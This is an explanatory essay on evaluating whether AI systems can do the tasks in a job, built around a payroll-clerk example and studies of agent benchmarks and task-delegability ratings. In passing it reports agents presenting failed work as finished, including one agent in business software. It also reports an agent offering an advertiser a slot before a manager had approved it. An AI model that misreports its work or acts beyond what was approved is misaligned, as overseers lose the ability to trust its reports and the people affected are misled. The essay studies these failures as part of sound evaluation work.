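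Davis and Hernández-Orallo disagree about what to test instead. Davis thinks the most reliable tests measure how well a system does a well-defined task in a particular workplace, including how it handles misspellings and unusual cases. He would rather see a list of strengths and weaknesses than a score out of 100. Hernández-Orallo considers it short-sighted to evaluate AI by tasks, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at others. For example, computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to reach human level at Go. He would measure general abilities, which also remain relevant when a job's tasks change.

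Whether to test abilities or tasks depends on what one wants to know. Predicting which jobs AI will be able to do in five years requires knowing about its abilities, and a list of tasks it passes today is a poor guide. An employer deciding whether a system can do this accountant's job now can test the tasks directly, without a theory of how abilities fit together. But the result holds only for those tasks, so the employer has to test again when the job changes.

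Davis also doubts that tests designed for people help much in predicting how technology will affect employment. Word processors largely displaced typists, even though they couldn't feed paper into a typewriter and nobody judged them by words per minute. This is a good reason not to use the per-task test to predict how many jobs there will be, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether a system can do the tasks in a job.

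#### Learning on the job

New accountants at a hospital can't do everything on their first day, because they don't know its software or which suppliers always send their invoices late. The employer expects to teach them, so a failure in the first week is weak evidence about what they will be able to do after six months.

A deployed AI model may not learn in this way. Its internal settings usually stay the same while people use it, so a correction has a lasting effect only if the scaffold saves it and supplies it again when needed, or if somebody retrains the model. A fair trial would give the system the same instructions and feedback as a new employee and check whether a correction made on Monday still has an effect on Friday. If it doesn't, a failure in the first week is much stronger evidence of how the system will perform in the sixth month than it would be for a person.

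#### Copies and new versions

Davis points out that people can copy a program from one computer to another quickly and at almost no cost. A careful trial of an AI system is more worthwhile because the result applies to every copy that has the same scaffold and does the same work, whereas a hospital that has tested one accountant knows little about the next. An examiner can also give a system the same task 20 times from the same starting point, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

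Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. In an office of ten accountants, one may notice a kind of error that the others miss, but ten copies of the same model may all miss it. Using one copy to check another would then give less protection than one would expect from the number of checkers.

A new version of a model is in effect a new candidate, because it may be better on average and still fail at something the previous version did well. People change too, but usually not so abruptly. Mollick expects organisations to have to repeat their tests several times a year as new models come out.

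### Two proposals for testing AI like an employee

Some proposals for testing AI already resemble hiring. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a "Turing-AGI Test" in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but Ng thinks a reasonable one is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He complains that companies promising AGI soon usually set a much lower bar.

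In his test, an AI system or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a browser and a video-call program. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, and neither the AI nor the human knows beforehand what the work will be. They might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

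Ng wants a judge to design the test for two reasons. Developers who know a fixed set of questions end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. A fixed set also covers only a narrow part of intelligence, while a judge can choose any kind of work. The original Turing test gave the judge the same freedom, but Ng dropped its aim of fooling the judge. When the Loebner Prize competition ran the original test, imitating human typing errors helped programs pass.

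Ng's test resembles probation more than any other hiring stage. It includes the training and feedback that exams leave out, and it lasts long enough for a system to use them. But unlike the per-task test, it is about AI in general, as Nilsson's employment test is, so a judge would have to try many kinds of work before a pass meant much. A few good days in a call centre would not show that a system could keep a hospital's accounts, or even handle a rare emergency call that never came up during the test.

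A test for a single job can combine Ng's secrecy with a published list of tasks. An accountant's job description is public, but the examiner can withhold the specific invoices and the errors in them. Employers do much the same with work-sample tests when candidates know they will have to reconcile an account but not which one.

Mollick thinks many organisations treat choosing an AI system as a software purchase and look for a model with good enough benchmark scores. When they hire people, they look for someone better than average and take particular care if that person will advise many others. He recommends taking the same care with AI by writing realistic scenarios from the organisation's own work, running each model through them several times and having experts assess the results.

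Despite the name, this "job interview" is mostly a work sample. Asking a system how good it is would be a poor substitute, because agents often present failed work as finished, as Li and colleagues found. Mollick also describes a method closer to an unstructured interview, which he calls benchmarking on "vibes". For instance, he asks every new image or video model for an otter on a plane and forms an impression. He finds this useful for individuals but too idiosyncratic for an organisation. Personnel psychologists similarly came to prefer structured interviews to unstructured ones.

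One of his experiments tested models on work that has no single right answer. He gave several models a short pitch for a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked each one ten times to rate its prospects from 1 to 10. He would have given it 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea favourably, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores.

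A difference of three or four points matters if a firm uses the same model to assess hundreds of proposals, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, since a model can overrate proposals consistently. For tasks like this, the employer needs cases whose outcome it already knows, such as old proposals that succeeded or failed, or at least experts who rate the proposals without seeing the model's answers.

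## How would one test a system against a job description?

Suppose the director of a furniture maker with 240 employees wants to know whether an AI system could do the job of the firm's only payroll clerk. An examiner would write down exactly which system is being tested, list the clerk's tasks, mark the essential ones and collect several real examples of each task. The firm would set a pass mark before the test. The system would then get the same access and briefing as a new hire and attempt the examples repeatedly. The examiner would record the cost, the time and any human help, give a separate verdict on each task, and repeat the test when the system changed.

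The name of a model is not enough to identify the system, because the same model can do much better with one scaffold, or "harness", than with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a software benchmark with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues found in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) that a different scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, which could reverse the verdict on a payroll task.

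*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends recording the model version, the scaffold, what the system may do with its tools, and the rules for retries and time limits. The furniture maker might record the 1 December version of Tally 3 (a fictional agent), with email, a spreadsheet program and permission to edit a copy of the payroll records, but no telephone.

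### Why the list is the hard part

O*NET OnLine's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists 21 task statements. Some, such as computing wages and deductions, are nearly ready to test, but others are too broad. For example, one statement covers giving employees and managers information about payroll, tax, benefits and union agreements. That includes both telling a new employee when payday is and explaining to a manager the union agreement's overtime rate for a public holiday. A system might manage only the first, so a single verdict on the statement would be misleading.

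Researchers trying to track the automation of AI research had the same problem. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, argues that forecasters rely on easily measured things such as computing power because nobody has a good list of what AI research consists of. The closest O\*NET occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of its 15 tasks is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. The three researchers found most of the other tasks just as vague. They don't blame O\*NET, which had to cover the whole US economy and predates language models.

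They wrote their own list from a literature review and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the course of a research project. Envisioning's glossary entry _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists them as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each category has its own inputs and outputs and splits into subcategories. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping models available to customers. Monitoring splits into tasks such as catching a problem during a run. The full list has more than sixty tasks, each with a description and concrete examples.

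The researchers split a task further if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions in tasks that call for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will do these well.

The rule works for payroll too. O*NET combines preparing and filing tax returns in one statement, but a system might prepare a return long before a firm lets it file one. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the examiner's guess about what will be hard for AI. Splitting also changes task coverage. A system that passes 18 of 20 tasks covers 90% of them by number. If the examiner splits one failed task into five and the system fails them all, coverage drops to 75%, although the system is no worse. The split doesn't change whether the system passes every essential task, which is one reason to prefer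 that question to a percentage.

The researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, and people don't use it |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up, that doesn't change how people work |
| 2 | Real improvements to parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
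| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Only a 5 clearly means full delegation. A 4 could count as a pass if the person only approves the result, as a manager might approve a clerk's payroll, but not if the person has to correct it. A task gets a 0 when nobody uses AI for it, even if AI could do it, so low scores can reflect a lack of adoption rather than a lack of capability.

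The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, which they call quite subjective. They expect to have missed some tasks and described others badly, and they note that even with a perfect list, someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each task. Some tasks may also become unnecessary. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways might never need to write a memo summarising their results. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

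An employer can avoid part of this last problem by describing results instead of methods. O*NET's payroll list includes distributing and collecting timecards, but the furniture maker has an electronic clock. The firm needs a correct record of everyone's hours by Monday, however the system produces it.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of exposure measures, quotes a warning by Eloundou and colleagues that task lists may leave out work "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". O*NET's 21 statements don't mention several things the clerk at the furniture maker does. She knows which supervisor forgets to approve time sheets and reminds him on Wednesday. If an email asks for an employee's wages to go to a new bank account, she phones the employee before changing anything. She also doesn't tell a curious manager why a colleague's pay went down.

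The examiner can find many of these duties by watching the clerk for a whole pay period, reading the record of past corrections, and asking whoever covers the clerk's holidays what went wrong. It also helps to ask other staff what they go to the clerk for. These methods will still miss some duties, especially those that come up only at the end of the tax year.

Unwritten duties also seem to be the ones AI agents handle worst. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day, in jobs from 60 occupations. Each agent got a position, an email address and a folder of the material that a new hire would receive, but no assigned task. It had to find its work in the inbox and in messages from colleagues played by another model. In one case, an agent acting as a television programming director offered an advertiser a new slot before the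 sales manager had approved it, and later told the advertiser that no date was confirmed.

On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technically difficult checks, but only 69.7% of those made difficult by other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. Agents would probably do better on an ordinary day, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. People found discretion hard too. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The furniture maker should therefore find out how often its clerk fails to be discreet before it demands perfect discretion from an AI system.

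*CoworkerBench* also shows how to test an unwritten duty, such as noticing a suspicious request to change bank details. A good test puts the request in an inbox among 40 routine emails and records what the system does. Asking the system whether the request looks suspicious would give away most of the answer.

Once the list is complete, the firm has to mark the essential tasks. O*NET records how often people do each task, but frequency is a poor guide to whether a task is essential. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which tasks workers want to automate, kept only tasks that people do more than once a month. That cutoff is reasonable for a survey of everyday work, but it could remove quarterly tax returns from a payroll clerk's job. As with the firefighter's rescue in disability law, the firm has to consider what would happen if nobody could do the task.

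### Examples, access and the pass mark

The firm will have to supply most of the examples itself. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET and found that they concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. The benchmarks largely omitted dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

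Past payrolls are a good source of test cases because the firm already knows the right answers, including corrections to mistakes that employees reported later. The examiner has to remove those answers from the files first. A random sample would miss most of the awkward cases. If one payslip in 100 includes a court-ordered debt deduction, a sample of 20 payslips has an 82% chance of containing none. The examiner should therefore deliberately include these deductions, backdated raises, people who resign halfway through a pay period, and workers with two jobs at different rates.

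Some examples should contain a problem that the request doesn't mention. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks of this kind, built with healthcare and finance professionals. In one, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out. Someone has entered a price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two much smaller errors but missed this one. A payroll version might be a supervisor's email asking for the usual bonus for someone who left last month.

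Errors that agents have made in similar work suggest further examples. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, agents paid people a full month's salary twice a month, and one recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in. Among the strongest models, 85% of erroneous attempts came from misreading the task or poor professional judgment and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet, so testing arithmetic alone would miss most of these errors.

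The system should get whatever a new clerk would: the payroll software, the staff handbook, the union agreement, and a list of who approves what. It should also be able to ask questions. Finley and colleagues told agents to work without asking for clarification, which makes a benchmark easier to run but is stricter than most offices. Lack of access can also make a system fail some tasks regardless of its ability. In O*NET's survey of payroll clerks, 72% said they talk on the telephone every day, and 83% said they have face-to-face discussions every day. If Tally 3 has no telephone, the firm can add one, leave those tasks with a person, or ask employees to send emails instead, though the last option changes the job itself.

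Small changes to the pass mark can greatly change the pass rate. In *DAYJOB*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of the healthcare attempts when it had to meet every criterion, but 62.4% when it had to meet only 90% of them. The lower standard isn't necessarily more realistic, because all criteria count equally, so an attempt can pass without meeting the most important one. The furniture maker can avoid this by separating requirements from preferences. For example, it could require every payslip to show the right amount and go to the right person, but still pass an attempt with a slightly clumsy covering email.

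### How many attempts?

A single success is weak evidence that a system can do a task reliably. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* completed 84% of tasks at least once in three tries, but only 50% all three times. The number of attempts an examiner needs depends on the success rate the firm requires. A system with a 90% success rate would pass 29 attempts in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight passes are good evidence that the true rate is higher than 90%. Equally good evidence of a rate above 95% takes 59 straight passes, and above 99% it takes 299.

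These numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent, so the examiner should use a different example for each. Thirty attempts at the same payslip show how consistently the system handles that payslip, but not how it will handle the next. Repeating an example is still useful after a failure, to find out whether the system can't handle it at all or handles it only some of the time.

The examiner also records how long each attempt took, what it cost and what people did to help. Even a little help can cost more than the AI. The median payroll clerk in the US earned $26.58 an hour in 2024, so ten minutes spent correcting an answer at that wage costs $4.43.

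### Who should judge the work?

The clerk knows the job best. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of knowledge for their "shadow evaluations". They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. These researchers had spent months on the same questions and could tell whether the agents had made progress. They firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

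Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may be biased, because the judges know an AI did the work and may prefer their own approach. A payroll clerk has a stronger reason for bias, since she might lose her job if the system passes. The manager who chose the system may want it to pass. One remedy is to mix the system's work with the clerk's, remove the names, and ask an experienced payroll clerk from another firm to grade both.

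Outside experts need to see finished work, because a task description alone leaves too much open to interpretation. In an OECD project that Kalamova describes, experts judged whether AI could do 13 tasks taken from occupational exams and found some of the descriptions ambiguous.

Another model is the cheapest judge, but it needs to be told what to look for. Barres and colleagues had five models grade agents' workdays without the checks written for each task, and four of the models missed more than half of the failures. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, finds that a marking scheme written for the specific task does the most to make automatic grades match human ones.

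A model that grades people's work well may still be worse at grading AI's. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a model's grades were on average almost identical to those of human reviewers, who often disagreed widely among themselves. On a stricter test, GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for an expert when grading answers written by people, but not when grading answers written by AI, which are the kind a per-task test produces.

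At the furniture maker, a simple program can compare wages with the correct amounts, so that part needs no judge. A model with a checklist could grade the emails, and a person could check a sample of its grades, including some passing ones. Whoever judges the work should look at the payroll records, because agents often report failed work as finished. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, describes an agent that never checked whether its correction of a wrong date had worked and reported the failed task as finished.

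### Giving the system a fair chance

A system may also fail because the examiner set it up badly. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, turned O*NET tasks from nine occupations into almost 5,000 test scenarios and gave an agent tools to complete them. But the tools they could find covered at most a third of the kinds of software that O*NET lists. More tools aren't always better, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

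A system that fails an essential task is worth retesting with another scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues first used Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, they repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold made by that model's developer, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes a poor scaffold a less likely explanation, although two projects are a small sample.

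The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the system until it passes. If an examiner tests ten prompts on 30 examples each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 90%, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 35% if the results are independent. The vendor should therefore be free to improve the prompts and tools on practice examples, but the examiner should judge the system on new examples that the vendor has never seen.

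### A result for the payroll clerk

The table below shows part of what the furniture maker's examiner might report, with invented results. The firm considers every task in the table essential. The last two tasks come from watching the clerk, not from O*NET.

| Task | Required success rate | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute an employee's wages and deductions | 99% | 300 of 300 | Pass |
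| Correct an earlier pay error | 90% | 30 of 30 | Pass |
| Prepare a payroll tax return | 90% | 30 of 30 | Pass |
| Reconcile the payroll with the bank statement | 90% | 29 of 30 | Undecided |
| Find discrepancies in time sheets | 90% | 19 of 30 | Unreliable |
| Answer a pay question by email | 95% | 51 of 60 | Unreliable |
| Answer a pay question by telephone | 95% | No attempts | Untested |
| Remind a supervisor to approve time sheets | 90% | 30 of 30 | Pass |
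| Hold a suspicious change of bank details | 99% | 0 of 30 | Unable |

The firm can conclude that this version of Tally 3, with these tools, cannot do the clerk's whole job. It never put a suspicious change of bank details on hold, so it could send someone's wages to a thief. The firm could program the payroll software to block every such change until a person has phoned the employee, but a person would still be doing that task.

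The reconciliation result is undecided because a system with a true success rate of 90% would pass at least 29 of 30 attempts about 18% of the time. A new set of 46 examples with at most one failure would settle it. For the emails, the examiner should read the nine failures. If they were all vague answers, the firm might let the system draft replies for the clerk to finish, but if one revealed a colleague's salary, the firm might not let the system answer at all.

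Tally 3 passed the wage calculations using correct time sheets supplied by the examiner. In a real pay period, it would use time sheets it had checked itself, and it missed discrepancies in 11 of 30 examples. It would then calculate the wrong wages even if its arithmetic was correct. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of this kind, in which an agent's results agree with one another but rest on the same unsupported assumption. Before handing over several connected tasks, the firm should have the system run a whole pay period on a copy of the records.

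The table does not show how much of the clerk's time the system could save. The four tasks it passed, out of nine, might take up most of the clerk's week or only one afternoon, and the firm would have to record the clerk's hours on each task to find out. The table also provides little evidence about the other roughly 161,100 payroll clerks in the US, whose employers have different software, rules and staff.

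When Tally 4 comes out, the examiner can start with the tasks that Tally 3 failed and, if the new version passes those, repeat the others on new examples. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* similarly suggests choosing real tasks from a job and regularly checking how much AI has improved at them. The examiner also needs to test again after a new union agreement or a change of payroll software, even if the AI system is the same.

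## How do AI systems fare across the task lists of many occupations?

The furniture maker's examiner needed hundreds of attempts to judge one system in one job. O*NET lists more than 900 occupations, so researchers who want results for the whole economy have to take shortcuts. Some run tests in which AI systems attempt an example of each task and someone judges the results. Others collect ratings, in which a person or a language model reads the task statement and estimates how much of the work AI could do, without any system attempting the task.

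A rating is a prediction, so it is only as good as the rater's understanding of the job and the AI system. But ratings cost little and can cover all of O*NET, including roofing and surgery. Tests provide stronger evidence about the tasks they include, though these are mostly ones that someone can set and mark on a screen.

### Testing written answers

The broadest test so far is by Mertens and colleagues at MIT. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 O*NET tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers first used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks that a language model could speed up by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786, or 63%. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for nearly all of these, each with everything needed for a written answer. The first round of judging reached 6,648 of these tasks.

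In one scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a party of five. Starters are half price before six o'clock, food and alcohol are taxed differently, and a plate of calamari is split between two of the bills. One model put $6 on each of those bills for the calamari, although $6 was the reduced price of the whole plate. Another model correctly put $3 on each.

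The judges lived in the US and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each one confirmed that the scenario was realistic, then scored answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Scores ran from 1 to 9 and reflected how a manager would see the answer. A 1 meant starting from scratch, and a 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful but needed edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because it failed their quality checks.

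An answer scoring 7 or more was usable without edits, which gives three possible pass marks:

| Pass mark | Meaning | Success rate, all models | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The success rates combine results from strong and weak models, ranging from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the lowest pass mark rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But they could still reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

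Results also varied by type of work. At the lowest pass mark, models succeeded in 49.8% of attempts at legal tasks and 69.0% of attempts at installation, maintenance and repair tasks. Management, computing and finance were all close to 56%, and office and administrative support, which includes payroll clerks, reached 63.9%. The repair score covers only tasks with a substantial written part, so a model that passes them might explain a fault well, but a person would still have to replace the broken part.

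#### Does success depend on the length of the task?

Task length made surprisingly little difference. If t is the number of minutes a person needs, the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted for the lowest pass mark is:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t

The MIT curve gives a success rate of about 68% for a ten-minute task, 63% for an hour and 57% for eight hours. The slope in METR's data on software tasks is four times as steep, at −1.08. At that slope, making a task ten times as long would reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%, compared with about 53% on the MIT curve.

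How steeply success rates drop with task length affects how workers would experience AI progress. If the curve is steep, models could quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them, which the researchers call a "crashing wave". If it is flat, success rates rise gradually for short and long tasks alike, which they call a "rising tide". Their data fit a rising tide. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

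The difference from METR's results may come from the kind of work, since a single bug can make a program useless, while a project report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. The judges' estimates of task length were also rough, which would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible.

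The word limit is harder to dismiss. The researchers told models to write no more than 700 words, to limit how much judges had to read. They argue that this would have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper. But it may also have made some long tasks easier. In one scenario, which a judge thought would take a week, the task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results. Someone who spent a week on this would probably write far more than 700 words, so if judges accept a good outline, the model has done only part of the week's work.

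#### The projection for 2030

For the best models, the odds of success at the lowest pass mark grew by about 50% a year. At that pace, a 60% success rate (odds of 1.5 to 1) would rise to 69% after one year (about 2.3 to 1) and 92% after five. The 2030 projection extends this trend, and its range reflects differences in task length. The same trend would raise the 70% success rate to about 80% by late 2026.

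Mertens and colleagues treat the projection as an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at the same pace, and they expect limits on spending, hardware and algorithmic improvement to slow it. The trend also comes from only six quarters of data. However, they gave every model the same prompt and no tools, so models with good scaffolding might already do better than the curve.

Even if the projection is right, AI may still be unable to do whole jobs in 2030. A system that passed each of 20 tasks 97% of the time would pass all 20 only 54% of the time if its failures were independent. The projection also doesn't show whether the remaining failures would be spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few that the models never pass.

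#### What the 60% leaves out

The study covers only tasks with a written part that AI seemed likely to help with. If we counted every task that GPT-4 screened out as a failure, and assumed that the 6,648 tasks were typical of those that passed the screen, the 60% success rate would drop to about 38%. That would be a harsh measure, since the models were never tested on the excluded tasks, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

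Even for the included tasks, a scenario may cover only part of the work. O*NET's list for one occupation includes assigning duties to workers and scheduling shifts. The matching scenario describes a 150-room hotel with a wedding on Saturday, a broken lift and two housekeepers who have called in sick, and the task is to write a weekend roster. The better of two published answers is impressive. It lists every shift, and the hours add up to its stated total of 514, well within the limit of 760. But a hotel manager would first have to find out who was sick and when the clean linen would arrive, and after sending out the roster would have to deal with the receptionist who can't work on Sunday.

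The scenarios supply all the facts, and the models cannot open a file, use the hotel's software or ask a question. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes some aspects of real work. Agents can now do many of these things, so the limits could cause the study to underestimate AI performance on some tasks and overestimate it on others.

The 60% also can't be compared with a human success rate, because no people answered the scenarios. The judges compared each answer with their own idea of an average worker. Experienced workers limited to 700 words and without their usual files would surely have failed some scenarios too.

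### Testing agents with tools

The Open Source Economic Index, which Somerstep and colleagues published in June 2026, tests something closer to office work. In each of nearly 5,000 scenarios, an AI agent has to use software to complete a request. The scenarios cover 130 O*NET tasks in nine occupations. In one, a human resources specialist wants an employee to take a programming test. The agent has to find the employee in the staff records, check that she has a day of training leave left, write a question, build the quiz and schedule the exam.

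The agent was Kimi-k2.5, an older relative of the Kimi-K3 model that Li and colleagues tested. It got about 60% of the required tool calls right, using the correct tool with the correct details. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended sequence of steps, where 4 means the right sequence with minor gaps. It averaged 3.7 for how well its statements matched what the tools had returned, where 3 means notable unsupported claims. It scored highly on all three measures in only a small proportion of scenarios.

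The agent was therefore better at the outline of the work than at the details. Details matter a great deal in a job like payroll, because a clerk who does every step in the right order but enters the wrong employee number still pays the wrong person. The agent also got fewer tool calls right when more tools were available.

In about 3,200 further scenarios, the researchers left out something the agent needed, such as the date of an interview, and had a model play a user who could supply it. Most commonly, the agent asked for some, but not all, of the missing details. Working with the simulated user helped the agent complete the sequence of steps, but it also made more mistakes in its tool calls and more unsupported claims, so a human colleague would still have to check the details.

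These results are weaker evidence about real offices than a reader might expect from the number of scenarios. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, did the work, and simulated the software and the user. A language model then judged the work. Nobody with experience of the occupations checked whether the requests were typical, and simulated software may respond more helpfully than a real staff database. The marking may also have been too strict in places, because each scenario had one list of required tool calls and the agent got no credit for completing a step without the listed tool.

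The second part of the index measures adoption. Somerstep and colleagues matched almost 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks and found that people used AI for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. Handa and colleagues' figure for Claude was about 4%. Somerstep and colleagues conclude from both parts of the index that the risk of AI replacing whole occupations may be minimal. But one model's results in nine occupations only weakly support such a broad conclusion, especially since newer models are much stronger.

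### Rating every task statement

The Agent Delegability Index covers far more occupations because it uses ratings of tasks and didn't require agents to perform them. In October 2026, for *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task statements in an O*NET release. They instructed the models to judge what publicly available agents could do at that date. These agents could run code, browse the web, operate a computer and handle files, but had no body.

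The models put each task at one of four levels. When they disagreed, the lower level counted.

| Level | What an agent could do | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no meaningful role | Nothing that would speed up a substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| 1, augmentation | Help at each step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| 2, partial delegation | Complete substantial steps alone, while a person does an essential step or checks and corrects the work | 47.6% |
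| 3, full delegation | Complete the whole task, so that a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

Half of the statements describe tasks that can be at least partly delegated, but only about 450 describe tasks that can be fully delegated. According to the models' estimates, full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often part of physical work or a conversation. Longer ones usually include a step that still needs a person, such as a decision or a signature.

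The models also recorded four possible barriers: the need for physical presence, a legally accountable person, trust between people, or access to systems and places an agent would not normally reach. The physical barrier affected most manual work. Accountability and trust came up less often in clerical work than in professional or managerial work, which helps explain why clerical tasks had the highest share of full delegation.

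In office work, the most common barrier was lack of access. It is also the easiest for an employer to remove, sometimes by giving the agent a login. The definition of full delegation already assumes that the agent has access, so this barrier alone should not keep a task at level 2. The two models may not always have applied the definition this way.

#### Can an agent do every task in any occupation?

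Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño sorted the tasks into 433 groups of occupations from an international classification, and gave more weight to important and frequent tasks. In 13 groups, every task was at least partly delegable. The shares that were fully delegable were much lower, as these five of the 13 groups show:

| Group | Share fully delegable | Share of working time an agent could take over |
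|---|---|---|
| Coding and proof-reading clerks | 67.7% | 79.6% |
| Contact centre salespersons | 43.1% | 79.0% |
| Accounting associate professionals | 35.5% | 73.3% |
| Payroll clerks | 16.1% | 73.9% |
| Database designers and administrators | 6.4% | 64.6% |

The "coding" clerks at the top convert information into codes for processing and do not write software. Even in their group, almost a third of the work by weight could not be fully delegated.

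The published results imply that no group reached 100%. Only the 13 groups could have, and the highest share published for ten of them is 67.7%. For the other three, the models estimated that an agent could take over at most 62.6% of the working time, which is hard to reconcile with full delegation of every task. If the ratings are right, an agent could not do the whole task list alone for any occupational group in October 2026.

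The result for payroll clerks depends heavily on whether partial delegation counts. All 21 of their tasks can be at least partly delegated to AI, but that doesn't mean AI can do everything a payroll clerk does. Only 16.1% of the work by weight can be fully delegated, which would be three or four tasks if all had equal weight.

Across 146 countries, the index puts 35.2% of work at partial delegation or above and 2.5% at full delegation. The first figure ranges from 22.5% in low-income countries to 48.7% in high-income ones, mainly because poorer countries have more farming and other manual work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe these figures as shares of task time, but they weight tasks by importance and frequency, not hours. They also assume that people in an occupation do the same tasks in every country as in the US.

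#### How far to trust the ratings

Both raters are Anthropic models and may make the same mistakes about work, but their ratings differed on about a third of the tasks. The share of the world's work that is at least partly delegable would be 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's. The published figure uses the lower of the two ratings for each task, so it is almost the same as Sonnet's.

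The wording of the instructions also affected the ratings. With a neutral introduction, Sonnet rated 37.6% of a sample of 1,500 tasks as at least partly delegable. When the introduction described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share rose to 56.8%, although the tasks and the agents were the same.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño originally planned to check how far such ratings can be trusted by having three people independently rate 1,500 tasks. To save time and money, they instead used a single set of ratings for 300 tasks, which Jiménez Londoño produced with the help of students. The raters had not seen the models' answers, but Jiménez Londoño coauthored the index and so was not an independent judge of it. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so we can't tell how much the human raters disagreed.

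The human and model ratings agreed well on the study's measure, scoring 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the measure counts a disagreement of one level only a ninth as much as a disagreement of three levels, so it gives little weight to the difference between partial and full delegation, which matters most for replacement. The human raters considered 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, but the models' combined rating for 42 of those was partial delegation.

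The 2.4% figure is therefore much less certain than it looks. People using the same definitions might well have arrived at a figure several times as high. People and the models mostly agreed that an agent could do those 42 tasks, but disagreed about whether a person would still need to check the result. Testing an agent on the tasks would be a better way to resolve that disagreement than asking more raters.

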